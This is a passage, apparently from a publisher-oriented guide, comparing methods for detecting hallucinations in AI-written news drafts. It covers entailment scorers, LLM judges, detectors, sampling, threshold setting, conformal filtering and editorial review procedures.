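The average score is 0.72, and three of the four claims have support. Both figures make the summary look mostly sound, although it gives readers the wrong month. Averages are fine for comparing two models over thousands of drafts. To decide whether one draft can go out, the lowest score is more useful, because one bad claim is enough to mislead. (How low is too low is a matter of setting the filter's threshold, which needs separate treatment.)

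None of these calculations penalises omissions. If the model had dropped its second sentence and corrected the month, every claim would pass, and readers would not learn that a charity might save the pool. Liu and colleagues similarly note that a model can raise research scores just by making fewer claims.

### Four kinds of scorer

Publishers can choose among small entailment models, general language models used as judges, purpose-built detectors, and methods that run the writing model several times and check whether its outputs disagree.

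| Scorer | What it needs | Speed and cost | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | The claim and the source passage | Fast and cheap; a small one can run on the publisher's own machine | Errors in fluent text and in summaries of long articles |
| Language model as judge | The draft or claim, and preferably the source | Usually a paid call for each claim or draft; slower with long reasoning | Plausible errors, if it has no source |
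| Dedicated detector | The draft and source, or the writing model's internal signals | From very cheap to the cost of a large model | Errors unlike those in its training examples |
| Repeated sampling | The writing model and its original instructions | Often 5 to 10 times the cost of writing one answer | Errors that the model repeats every time |

#### Entailment models

Early entailment models often worked on single sentences. In 2024, Tang and colleagues published MiniCheck, a small model trained on artificial examples of supported and unsupported claims. According to Hobbs and Hinson, it matched GPT-4, then a leading general model. Tang and colleagues also assembled what has become the standard test, LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document.

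LLM-AggreFact reports *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of the share of supported claims that a checker passes and the share of unsupported claims that it catches. A checker that passes everything scores 50%. Plain accuracy can be misleading when most claims are supported. Ren compared judges with physicians on whether medical answers met a list of criteria, and marking every criterion as "met" agreed with the physicians 85% of the time, more often than the judge that Ren chose.

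In November 2026, the best system on the public leaderboard averaged 79.5% balanced accuracy across eleven datasets. The top places belong to "decision models", a type of model introduced in 2026 that answers a closed question with a probability instead of writing text. They do much worse on full news articles with summaries of several sentences, which are the material closest to a news site's own. The six systems with the best averages scored 63.9% to 67.8% on this material.

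Hobbs and Hinson report 76.5% on those news summaries for GauntletScore, their own company's system. It checks each claim with two fast decision models and, when those don't confidently agree that the source supports the claim, with a slower general model. A contradiction counts only if two of the three find it. A company's test of its own product deserves some suspicion, but this one had better safeguards than most. Hobbs and Hinson froze the system before the test, ran each of the 29,320 claims once, and released the individual verdicts. The system needed the slower model for about four claims in five, so it isn't especially cheap to run. On a sample of 2,992 claims, the slower model alone scored 79.6%, against 80.0% for the full system, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A publisher might get most of the accuracy by asking one strong model one question per claim, although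 it would lose the stored record of how each verdict was reached.

The two fast models, used alone, passed about 89% of supported claims and caught about 67% of unsupported ones. At those rates, most flags will be wrong when few claims are unsupported. Suppose a site checks 1,000 claims, 50 of them unsupported. It would correctly flag about 34, miss about 16, and wrongly flag about 105 of the 950 supported claims, so only about a quarter of its flags would be correct.

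#### Language models as judges

A judge is a general model instructed to check text it did not write. It needs no further training, and it can handle long sources and explain its verdict, so many publishers will probably start with one. Its quality depends heavily on the model and the task. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested eight judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 624 pairs of claims and sources. The judges had to decide whether each source was relevant and whether it supported the claim, and no judge was best at both.

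A judge can also apply the wrong standard. Ren first tried gpt-oss-120b, an open model that had agreed reasonably well with physicians when marking medical answers against a list of criteria. It failed as a hallucination checker because it labelled refusals and omissions as hallucinations. Publishers should therefore test a judge on their own corrected drafts before relying on it, even if it has done well at a similar task.

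Some evidence suggests that an entailment model is steadier than a judge. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) tested checkers on correct answers that had been damaged by increasing amounts, so a good checker's scores should fall as the damage grows. When a language model split the text and a small entailment model scored it, the correlation between damage and score was −0.82. With a judge, it was −0.63. This isn't a clean comparison, because the judge had 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's size) and the splitter had 12 billion, although the researchers found judges generally weaker. These results are only weak evidence about the strongest current models.

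The strongest models can be very good judges. *HalluPeer* (2026) tested several checkers on 1,161 real peer reviews of scientific papers, in which experts had found 20 hallucinations. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 caught 17 of them and wrongly flagged 0.3% of the sound reviews, or about three. A smaller model that the researchers had trained for the task caught all 20, but it flagged 272 reviews. An editor using Claude would have about 20 flagged reviews to read. Catching the other three errors with the trained model would mean reading more than 250 sound reviews as well. Twenty errors are too few to show that the trained model catches a larger share of errors than Claude in general.

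#### Dedicated detectors

In Ren's medical study, around half of a hallucination detector's flags were wrong. Ren gave three language models the correct guideline passages for 2,989 questions about pregnancy, birth and newborn care, then ran Lynx-70B, a detector from the company Patronus, on every answer. Lynx's precision was between 0.36 and 0.57, depending on the model and the instructions. For one model under its basic instructions, Lynx flagged 79 answers that contradicted the guidelines or added to them, but also 63 that only left something out and 27 in which the model had declined to answer. Ren had GPT-5 re-read every flagged answer and discard the last two groups.

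Ren describes Lynx as having high recall, but there is little evidence for that. GPT-5 re-read 50 of the answers that Lynx had passed in each set, and projections from those samples put the share of all answers containing hallucinations at between 19% and 96%. Ren considers these estimates unreliable because they rise with the length of the answer, as GPT-5 marked down medically sound details that were absent from the passages. But under the definition of hallucination used here, an unsupported addition counts even if it is true, so Lynx may have missed many hallucinations. No clinician reviewed GPT-5's decisions.

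A second medical test had a similar result. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), a claim checker flagged between 141 and 157 claims in each of four versions of a question-answering system. When the flags were inspected, at most 50.6% of them turned out to be real hallucinations. Using the raw number of flags to estimate how often the system hallucinated would therefore have given a figure about twice too high.

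Detectors for errors in numbers catch some kinds more reliably than others, which matters for earnings briefs. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) compares one such detector with human labels on a small set of texts. The detector missed 1.1% of overt errors, but 46.6% of unsupported amounts given without further detail, such as "3.3 billion", and 45.7% of errors that the text only implied.

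Some detectors don't split the text into claims. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, trained detectors to mark the individual words that are wrong. Their smallest has 0.6 billion parameters, and on one set of mathematics problems it located errors better than a general model about 50 times its size. However, it also wrongly marked about 5% of the text in correct solutions, while the larger model marked almost none. They trained it on mathematics, so it may not detect a wrong name in a court report.

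#### Repeated sampling

A model that is guessing will often give a different answer each time. Sampling methods use this by running the same instructions several times and measuring how much the answers agree. If five versions of a summary give four different closing dates for the pool, at least some of them are wrong. These methods can work even when there is no source document to compare the draft with.

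Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Decoding Memories* that the extra writing takes 5 to 10 times as much computation as a single answer. The versions often begin with the same words, and by reusing the computation for those shared openings, the researchers made the process up to three times faster with no loss of accuracy. Even so, the method is still awkward for a site that publishes thousands of items a day.

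A worse problem is that models often repeat the same error. In *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026), a model asked three times what sport Masahito Noto plays answered baseball each time, though he is a footballer. The researchers separated wrong answers that a model mostly repeated from those that varied. Disagreement among a model's answers detected the varied errors well, but the repeated ones no better than chance. This comparison is partly circular, as they point out, because they used agreement both to sort the answers and to detect the errors. Repeated errors were still harder to detect when they used measures of disagreement that were separate from the sorting, though by a smaller margin. This held for all four models and all three sets of questions.

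On quiz questions with short answers, repeated errors made up between 16% and 77% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the questions. In a news summary, an ambiguous sentence in the article could well lead the model to the same misreading every time, and perfect agreement would then not show that the summary was correct.

### How the methods compare

Studies that compare these methods mostly report *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen hallucinated text a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. AUROC measures how well a detector ranks texts, regardless of the threshold a publisher later chooses, so an AUROC of 0.7 does not mean that the detector catches 70% of errors.

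*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six methods on 600 answers from four small language models. Self-evaluation performed best, with an AUROC of 0.688. In this method, the model that wrote the answer rates each of its own claims from 1 to 10. Repeated sampling scored 0.638 and an entailment model 0.584. A separate judge scored 0.510, hardly better than guessing.

Cherif also proposes saving money by sending low-risk answers to a cheap check. A program estimates each answer's risk from features such as its length and subject, then sends 40% of answers to the entailment model, 25% to repeated sampling and 35% to self-evaluation. This cuts the average from five model calls per answer to about three, which is roughly 1.7 times cheaper than using self-evaluation for every answer. The reported AUROC of 0.634 is a weighted average of the three methods' separate scores, and Cherif describes it as an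 upper bound. The saving is plausible, but the AUROC doesn't measure whether the program sends the right answers to the right check, so the quality of the combined system is still unknown.

There are other reasons to be careful with HalluScan. Three of the six methods tended to give correct answers higher risk scores than wrong ones, so Cherif reversed their scores before comparing the methods. One of the three has an AUROC of 0.454 after the reversal, so its original AUROC must have been 0.546 and the reversal made it worse. The models tested had 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, far fewer than the models a publisher would normally use. They answered general-knowledge questions, mostly without a source document, and an entailment model can't do much without one. The ranking is probably of very little use to a news site deciding which method to buy.

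*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader comparison of 16 detectors on 17 datasets, one of which consists of short news summaries. On those summaries, no detector reached an AUROC of 0.70 with any of the four main models. The best result was higher, about 0.84, on answers that a model had written from retrieved documents. No type of detector was best in every test, and asking a model to rate its own confidence was close to useless on summaries, with an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.56.

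The detectors in OpenHalDet differ in how much access to the model they need. Some use only the finished text, others need the probabilities that the model assigned to each word, and a third group reads the model's internal signals as it generates text. The highest scores mostly came from the third group, but several detectors in that group did worse than methods that used text alone. A publisher that rents a model over the internet usually can't see those internal signals.

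OpenHalDet's poor scores on summaries are not a good reason for a publisher to reject filters that check a summary against its article. Most of the detectors it tested look for signs of uncertainty in the writing model and never make that comparison. Li and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly weak model, to decide which answers were correct, and its mistakes would make the results less reliable. The entailment tests are the better guide for text with a known source, though their scores on news summaries were still modest, at 64% to 76%.

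### Where to put the check

Many AI writing tools work in stages, with a different model handling each. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, built a four-stage system of this kind to answer 140 questions about company filings. A Researcher pulled figures out of the filing, an Analyst made calculations, a Writer wrote the text, and a Reviewer tidied it. Each later stage received only the text from the stage before it, so the Reviewer could check whether a report was consistent but not whether it matched the filing.

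They planted 346 errors in the Researcher's output, changing amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points, and let the later stages work from the damaged text. They then tried to find the errors at each stage, once with a GPT-4o judge that had no access to the filing and once with a simple program that compared the numbers in the text with the correct ones.

| Text checked | Judge without the source | Number comparison | Either |
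|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's figures | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer's report | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer's final version | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

The errors became harder to find because they changed form. In Singh and Pawar's example, the Researcher gives Boeing's cost of sales as $71.2 billion instead of the correct $63.1 billion. The Analyst calculates an 8.3% rise from that figure, and the Writer attributes the rise to supply chain trouble. A program can check the first figure against the filing, but the filing doesn't state the growth rate, and the Writer's explanation makes the mistake harder to notice.

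A better judge model helps only up to a point. The strongest one tested caught 87% of the errors planted in the Researcher's output, compared with 72% for GPT-4o, and models released since would probably catch more. But without the filing, a judge can only assess whether a figure is plausible, and $71.2 billion is a plausible cost for Boeing.

The fall in detection from 97.7% to 76.3% may overstate how hard the planted errors are to detect. The Writer may have left some of them out of the report, which would be harmless but seems to count as a miss. In a second experiment, where a different model wrote the reports, only 60.7% of the planted errors survived to the final version without any checking.

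In that second experiment, 16.2% of the planted errors survived when there was a check after every stage, compared with 58.4% when there was a single check at the end. This is not a fair test of a publisher's final check. Singh and Pawar set up theirs to detect errors without correcting them, so it could hardly have reduced the number that survived. A real publisher could block the report or send it back.

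The first check alone caught 75.4% of the planted errors, almost as many as the 76.9% caught by all three checks together. Only one of the 266 interventions was a false alarm. Correcting the text was harder than finding the error. In 87 of the 266 cases, the next stage removed the false figure but never put in the right one, leaving a gap in the report.

A publisher whose tool works in stages should therefore check figures, names and dates as soon as a model extracts them, before another model calculates or writes anything from them. Checking is also easiest at this point, because a simple program can do much of it. The tool should link each extracted fact to its place in the source, so that later checks don't require another search.

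The early check can't replace one on the final text. Singh and Pawar planted every error at the first stage, which made the first check look best. That check can't catch a quotation the Writer later invents or notice that the Reviewer has cut a qualification. The last automatic check should run after all automatic changes, including any to the headline and phone notification.

The check should also use the original source. If a site turns an article into a summary and the summary into a notification, comparing the notification with the summary will miss any mistake copied from the summary. "Harwick pool to close in December" matches the faulty summary, and only the article shows that the month is wrong.

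### Errors that are already in the source

Faithfulness checks can't detect errors in the source article. In the worked example, the council mistyped the repair cost and the article repeated it, so the claim scored 0.95. Even a filter that caught every unfaithful claim would pass it.

An entailment check would probably also have approved Copilot's outdated answer about a bird flu vaccine trial, since the old BBC article supported it. Entailment checks don't test whether a source is current, so rejecting old pages requires a separate filter that compares dates.

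More faithful models don't solve this either. Ren found that a small, faithful model reproduced whatever passages it received and did not fill gaps from its own knowledge. That is desirable when the passages are good, but when they are wrong, such a model repeats the mistake, while a less faithful one might occasionally correct it by accident.

Disagreement in the sources can sometimes reveal an error in them. Ren traced 16 of the detector's flags to medical guidelines that contradicted themselves, rather than to errors by the model. A publisher can look for such disagreements by giving the filter a second, independent document. With both the press release and the engineer's report, the filter might detect that one gives £1.4 million and the other £2.4 million, although it can't determine which is right. A second news story based on the same press release would repeat the error, so the filter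 would find no disagreement.

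## Setting the filter and dealing with flagged statements

A filter that scores claims flags every claim below a threshold that the publisher chooses. A higher threshold catches more false claims but also flags more true ones, so the right setting depends on how much harm a missed error would do and what happens to flagged claims.

### A worked example with 1,000 summaries

Suppose a news site runs 1,000 summaries of ten claims each through a filter, and 2% of the claims are false. That makes 200 false claims and 9,800 true ones. If the filter catches 80% of the false claims and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones, it flags 160 false claims and 490 true ones, and misses the other 40 false claims. Only about a quarter of the 650 flags are correct, because true claims outnumber false ones by 49 to 1.

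If errors are independent, about 18% of ten-claim summaries (1 − 0.98¹⁰) contain at least one false claim before filtering. If the site removes or corrects all 160 false claims that the filter caught, the share falls to about 4% (1 − 0.996¹⁰).

The table shows what happens if the site moves the threshold. The recall and false alarm rates are invented, but real filters show the same pattern.

| Threshold | Recall | False alarms, as a share of true claims | Claims flagged | False claims that escape | Summaries with a flag | Summaries with an escaped error |
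|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 1% | 218 | 80 | 20% | 8% |
| Middle | 80% | 5% | 650 | 40 | 49% | 4% |
| High | 95% | 20% | 2,150 | 10 | 91% | 1% |

Each increase in the threshold adds more false alarms per extra false claim caught than the last. Moving from the low threshold to the middle one adds about 10 false alarms for each extra false claim caught, and moving from the middle to the high one adds 49.

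The share of claims that are false, or base rate, matters as much as the threshold. If the site switches to a better model and only 0.5% of claims are false, the middle threshold still flags about 538 claims, but just 7% of the flags are correct. If 10% of claims are false, 64% of the flags are correct, but the filter misses 200 false claims and about 18% of summaries still contain one. A site should therefore set the threshold separately for each product and check it again whenever the model changes. Each check requires labeling some drafts by hand, including claims that the filter passed, because the flags don't show which false claims it missed.

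Errors in real drafts probably cluster, which reduces the filter's benefit. If the 200 false claims were all in 50 summaries, four in each, only 5% of summaries would be faulty at the start. The filter would have to catch all four false claims to clean a summary, and with 80% recall it would do so about 41% of the time. About 3% of summaries would still be faulty, a much smaller improvement than the fall from 18% to 4%.

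A publisher can also set a threshold for how serious an error must be before it is flagged. The detector in *HalluDetect* (Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues, 2025), built for an Indian consumer-law chatbot, rates each suspected hallucination from 1 to 5 and drops those below 4. It gave an unsupported phone number a 5 and a polite offer of further help a 1. The better of its two versions had a precision of 54% and a recall of 94%. Two existing detectors had slightly higher recall but a precision of about 30%, partly because they flagged suggestions and questions. The comparison may favour HalluDetect, since the annotators seem to have worked from its flags.

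### Delete, rewrite, hold or send to an editor

Deleting a flagged claim is the easiest response and takes almost no time. At the middle threshold, though, it would remove 490 true statements along with the 160 false ones. It can also change the meaning of what remains. For example, a draft might read, "Police arrested a 34-year-old man on Tuesday. They released him without charge on Wednesday." If the filter wrongly flags the second sentence and cuts it, the remaining sentence is true, but readers will think the man is still a suspect. Deletion is fairly safe for background the model has added, such as the year a swimming pool opened, but risky for denials, conditions, attributions and outcomes.

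A model can instead rewrite the flagged claim, which keeps more of the text. This requires at least one more model call and then another check. The rewrite may introduce a new error, or it may weaken the sentence until it passes the filter, as when "The pool will close in September" becomes "The pool may close later this year". False alarms are a particular problem because the model is then asked to fix a correct sentence.

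Holding the item keeps an error from readers while the hold lasts, but at the middle threshold the site would hold almost half of its summaries. That may be acceptable for a summary above an article, because the site can publish the article without it. Delaying an evacuation alert is much worse. Someone also has to check the claim or find a better source during the hold, because releasing the item automatically after an hour would only delay the error.

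An editor can recognise a false alarm and repair a sentence without losing its meaning. But at two minutes per flag, reviewing 650 flags would take almost 22 hours. An editor who finds that three flags in four are wrong may also start dismissing flags without reading them.

The best response to a flag often depends on the kind of claim. If a number contradicts a single clear figure in the source, software can copy in the right figure without using a model to write anything. If a sentence gives unsupported background, software can delete the whole sentence. An editor should review flagged accusations, quotations and attributions. A summary with three or more flags is probably best discarded and regenerated. These rules are judgement calls, and a site should test them on its own drafts before adopting them.

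### How well automatic rewriting works

The most detailed evidence comes from *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (November 2026). GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions from memory. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, split each answer into claims and compared them with passages from four European heart guidelines. When the smaller model judged that a passage contradicted a claim, GPT-5.4 received the claim with a short reason and rewrote the answer, for up to three rounds. The researchers tried four ways of searching the guidelines and ran each three times, producing 1,920 final answers.

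The checker flagged 606 claims in the first drafts, but only 284 (47%) were real hallucinations. It wrongly flagged 235 claims that agreed with the guidelines, and the other 87 followed another source or a different edition of the guidelines. After rewriting, 32 of the 1,920 final answers (1.7%) still contained a known error.

The final answers contained 49 known false claims, down from 284, which is a nearly sixfold reduction. The researchers call the reduction roughly an order of magnitude, but they are comparing 284 claims with 32 answers.

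The 1.7% also excludes errors that the checker missed. To estimate how common these were, a physician reviewed 100 claims that the checker had accepted, without seeing its verdicts. From this review, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, with a plausible range of 0.7% to 6.7%. The checker accepted about seven claims per answer, so if errors were independent, roughly one answer in five would contain an undetected error. Many of these errors would be small, such as an accepted claim that gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170.

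Rewriting also introduced 17 of the 49 known false claims in the final answers. Many flags concerned the same claim in different runs, so the researchers grouped them into 59 hallucinations and 75 correct claims that the checker had wrongly flagged. Rewriting cleanly corrected 38 of the 59 hallucinations, but it turned 15 of the 75 correct claims into errors and weakened another 17.

At those rates, rewriting would do about as much harm as good in the example of 1,000 summaries. It would cleanly correct about 103 of the 160 false claims the filter caught, and turn about 98 of the 490 true claims it wrongly flagged into errors. This is a crude extrapolation, because a second check would catch some of the damage, and a model that could see the source passage should do better than one given only a short reason. But it suggests a publisher should reduce false alarms before letting a model rewrite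 flagged claims automatically.

Running several checks can help. In the cardiology study, 56% of the claims that the checker flagged under all four search methods were real hallucinations, compared with 26% of those flagged under only one. A single run caught 36% to 41% of the known hallucinations, and three runs together caught 71% to 80%. However, each run seems to have started from a newly written answer, so some of the "missed" errors may not have been in the text. Checking one fixed draft three times would probably help less. A second model can also help decide which claims an editor should read. Of the 11 accepted claims that GPT-5.4 disputed, 3 were wrong, compared with 2 of the other 89.

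Some of these findings probably carry over to news. A news summary has a fixed source, as the medical answers did, so false alarms can lead to harmful rewrites there too. The cost should also be manageable, since the pipeline cost less than two cents per answer. The size of the improvement is less likely to carry over. GPT-5.4 wrote without the guidelines, whereas a news site would normally give the model the article from the start, leaving fewer errors to correct. The guidelines were also authoritative and hand-checked, unlike a police statement on a developing story.

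Anaokar and colleagues found that rewriting also reduced errors in the consumer-law chatbot. With no controls, the chatbot averaged 0.82 hallucinations per reply. An extra model that edited the whole reply cut this to 0.45, and a more elaborate version that checked each claim separately cut it to 0.59. But hallucinations appeared in 50% of conversations with claim-by-claim checking, compared with 57% with whole-reply editing and 60% with no controls. These results don't establish which method is better. The test used a small writing model and only 30 simulated conversations per version, and the researchers counted hallucinations with their own detector, which is wrong about half the time it flags something.

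#### Using other models to correct a draft

A publisher with no source document can compare a draft with what other models write. Goel, Schwartz and Qi (2025) describe such a system, FINCH-ZK, in *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency*. It asks several models reworded versions of the same question, collects ten answers, and compares each sentence of the draft with them. A model then rewrites the sentences that conflict with those answers and revises the whole text.

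On 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions, this raised the accuracy of Claude 4 Sonnet from 71.7% to 75.8%, or about eight more correct answers. Llama 4 Maverick improved from 68.2% to 76.8%. For Claude, the average time rose from 11.1 to 37.9 seconds and the cost rose to about 40 times that of a single answer. Cheaper versions did worse. With three comparison answers, Claude's accuracy fell below its original 71.7%, to 69.7%, and with all ten answers from Claude itself, accuracy did not improve. These models are now old, and newer ones may gain more or less.

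Like repeated sampling, the system fails when the models share an error. It also tends to add material. In one example, the draft said the computer scientist Leslie Lamport earned his doctorate at Berkeley. The system corrected this to Brandeis, but also added his date of birth and several more achievements and awards. People preferred the revised answers in 42 of 50 comparisons, but those answers were about 50% longer. Such additions would be unfaithful in a news summary, so the system is better suited to text with no fixed source.

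### Conformal filtering

Conformal filtering chooses the threshold so that deleting every claim below it gives a statistical guarantee. The procedure comes from Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, and works as follows:

1. Collect *n* earlier drafts like the ones that the filter will check, split them into claims, and give each claim a confidence score.
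2. Have people mark each claim true or false. These labelled drafts are the *calibration set*.
3. For each draft, find the lowest threshold that would have removed all its false claims. This is just above the score of its highest-scoring false claim.
4. Choose an acceptable error rate, α. Sort the *n* thresholds from lowest to highest and take the one at the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/n quantile, where the half-brackets mean "round up".
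5. In each new draft, delete every claim that scores below that threshold.

The guarantee is that all the remaining claims in a new draft are true with probability at least 1−α.

Suppose a publisher has 99 labelled drafts and sets α at 0.1. Then (99+1)(1−0.1) is 90, so the publisher uses the 90th lowest of the 99 thresholds. If a new draft is like the old ones, the threshold it needs is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the other 99. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and in that case the publisher's threshold is strict enough to remove every false claim from the draft.

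If the threshold is 0.90, the filter removes only the December claim from the pool summary in the earlier example, because that claim scored 0.03 and the other three scored at least 0.94. But if ten of the 99 old drafts contained false claims that scored about 0.96, the threshold would rise to about 0.96. The filter would then also remove the true claims about the charity and the repair cost, leaving only the one about the vote.

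#### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies to whole drafts, so with α at 0.1, up to 100 of 1,000 filtered summaries could still contain a false claim. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because 82% of the summaries in the example had no false claims before filtering. A 99% target needs at least 99 labelled drafts, and with exactly 99, the publisher has to use the strictest threshold that any of those drafts requires.

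The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets the publisher might have collected. With one particular set of 99 drafts, the true figure could easily be 87% or 93%.

"True" means whatever the people who labelled the calibration set took it to mean. If they compared the claims with the source article, the guarantee covers only faithfulness to that article. It also doesn't cover omissions, so a filter could cut the sentence saying the man was released without charge and still meet its target.

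#### How much text is lost

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three collections. For short biographies, the filter removed about half of the claims and raised the share of outputs with no false claims from about 25% to about 80%. In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, it removed his date of birth and a sentence about award nominations but kept the outline of his career. For questions from Google searches, it removed about a quarter of the claims and raised the share of outputs with no false claims by about 15 percentage points.

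Higher targets can remove nearly everything. For a September 2026 study, Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, filtered answers that two small models had written from retrieved documents. They used 60 questions from each of three collections. Without filtering, 56% to 76% of the answers had support for every claim. The filter roughly met both of its targets, at this cost:

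| Target | Answers with every remaining claim supported | Claims kept | Answers with any text left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89–91% | 20–60% | 32–78% |
| 95% | 96–97% | 4–31% | 10–51% |

The second column counts an empty answer as a success. In the worst case, GPT-4o-mini answering search questions, the filter met the 95% target but emptied about 90% of the answers, and only 72% of the rest were fully supported. At an 80% target, 70% of the non-empty answers were fully supported, so raising the target made the remaining answers hardly any more reliable. Publishers should ask any supplier offering such a guarantee how many outputs end up empty and how accurate the rest are.

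A better score would reduce the number of true claims lost. Rehman and Yeh scored claims mainly by how closely they resembled the retrieved documents and the question, so "The pool will close in December" can score well against an article about the pool closing in September. The entailment models described earlier are more suitable. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a small entailment model's scores were as good as or better than a language model's confidence scores, and took far less computation. Every scorer they tried still lost many true claims at high targets.

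#### Breaking news and other changes

The guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, meaning that the calibration drafts and the new draft could be shuffled into any order without affecting the probabilities. In practice, the new draft has to be like another one picked at random from the same source as the calibration drafts. Changing the writing model, its instructions or how the tool searches can break this condition. In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026), for example, a model decides whether to search again, and the scores depend partly on the query that first found each passage. If a publisher changed how such a tool searches, the old threshold might no longer be right.

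Breaking news also violates the condition. A publisher might calibrate its filter on stories about council meetings and company results, then use it on the first reports of an earthquake. Sources for those reports are less detailed and contradict each other, and early death tolls are soon out of date. False claims are likely to be more common, and they may also score higher because an early report supports them.

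Chen and colleagues tested similar changes, though not on news. They calibrated filters on claims written by GPT-4, then applied the filters to text from other models. Accuracy often fell below the target, most clearly in mathematics. When they replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test drafts with plausible false ones, the share of drafts without errors dropped sharply. Adding as many false claims to the calibration set restored the guarantee, but left far more outputs empty. Adding too few did not restore it. A newsroom can't know in advance how many false claims tomorrow's drafts about an earthquake will contain, so it shouldn't rely on the guarantee for them.

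The guarantee can also hold overall while some topics have far more errors than others. Suppose a site publishes 800 match reports and 200 court reports, and after filtering, 96% of the match reports but only 66% of the court reports are free of false claims. Overall, 90% are clean, so the site meets its 90% target even though about a third of its court reports contain a false claim. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) reports this problem in filtered biographies, which were less reliable for people the model had probably read little about.

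The filter can be calibrated so that the guarantee holds within each group, such as each topic. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) combines this idea with scores from several models and reports keeping substantially more true claims than earlier methods. A publisher would need enough labelled drafts for every group, which may be hard for a small court desk.

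Cherian and colleagues also let the target vary from one answer to the next. With a fixed 90% target, their filter deleted almost all of an answer about how often people need a shingles vaccine. With a 63% target, it kept almost all of the answer. A 63% chance of being free of errors is too low for publication, but the number could help editors decide which drafts to review. They also trained a score that combines four simpler ones, which raised the average share of claims kept on medical questions from 24% to 39% at the 90% target.

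#### Claims that depend on each other

The basic method treats each claim as independent, so it can delete one that a later claim needs. If a draft says that a charity offered £50,000 for the pool and then doubled its offer, deleting the first claim leaves the second meaningless. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by having a model map which claims depend on which. The filter then keeps a claim only if it also keeps everything the claim depends on. On competition mathematics problems, this method reached 90% factuality by this stricter standard and kept close to 80% of the claims.

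The surviving claims can also be a starting point for a new draft. When Rubin-Toles and colleagues gave a model its own filtered solutions and asked it to fill the gaps, its error rate fell from 28% to about 11%, compared with about 17% when the solutions were filtered by the basic method. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (Mo, Tan and Zhang, 2026) checks each step of a physics solution as the model writes it. When a step fails, the system tries another route from the steps that already passed. These checks rely partly on fixed physical laws, and a news site has nothing comparable to test a claim against.

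The mapping may not work well for news. When Rubin-Toles and colleagues tried it on biographies, the maps were nonsensical and some were circular, because most facts about a person's life don't follow from each other. Many news summaries are also lists of facts with few links, such as a condition, a cause or a second offer. For these, a simpler rule may be enough: if the filter deletes a claim that another sentence refers to, it should also delete that sentence or send the summary to an editor.

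## Editing AI drafts by hand

An editor who receives an AI draft has to find errors that an automatic filter missed or could only flag as possible. This differs from checking a human writer's draft. Gizmodo's *CNET Is Reviewing the Accuracy of All Its AI-Written Articles* points out that an editor can usually assume a human writer tried to be accurate, whereas every phrase of an AI draft is open to doubt. An editor can also ask a reporter where a fact came from, but a model asked the same question may hallucinate its answer.

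### An editing procedure

Researchers don't seem to have tested a complete procedure for editing AI drafts. The following order is reasonable, given what they know about how reviewers make mistakes.

1. Read the source material before the draft, and note what the item has to get right. For the Harwick story, that includes the vote, the month, the cost and the charity's chance to save the pool.
2. Go through the draft one claim at a time and find the passage that supports each. Check who said or did it, when, under what conditions, and what each number measures.
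3. Look up any claim that the source doesn't support, or cut it.
4. Compare the draft with the notes from step 1 to see what is missing.
5. Edit for style and length, and write or check the headline.
6. Compare everything that changed in step 5 with the source again.
7. Publish the item, send it back for a new draft or reject it.

Editing for style comes late because an editor who starts by polishing sentences can spend ten minutes on a draft and noticeably improve it without ever opening the source.

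The reviewer needs to know the subject and should preferably not be the person who generated the draft. If the draft is a rewrite of a staff story, the reporter who wrote the original is the obvious choice. A sensitive story also needs a second reader who has not seen it before.

The reviewer should have everything the model had. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* is a 2026 study of people revising AI-written audio descriptions, which are spoken accounts of what a video shows, for people who can't see it. One draft mentioned chili sauce because the model had read the video's YouTube description. The editing screen didn't show that description, so the editors couldn't see where the detail had come from.

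Finally, the reviewer needs the power to reject a draft without writing a replacement. An editor with a long queue and no easy way to refuse an item will tend to approve it. According to the European Commission's guidelines, a publisher that relies on editorial control to leave off the EU's AI label already needs this power.

### Why fluent text hides errors

A model can write a false sentence as smoothly as a true one, so editors who have learned to slow down at awkward sentences can miss its errors. That habit works better on human drafts, because people often write awkwardly about subjects they don't understand. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites earlier research in which people found fluent, well-structured answers more trustworthy whether or not they were accurate. People also tended to trust answers with references, even fabricated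 ones, until they checked the references.

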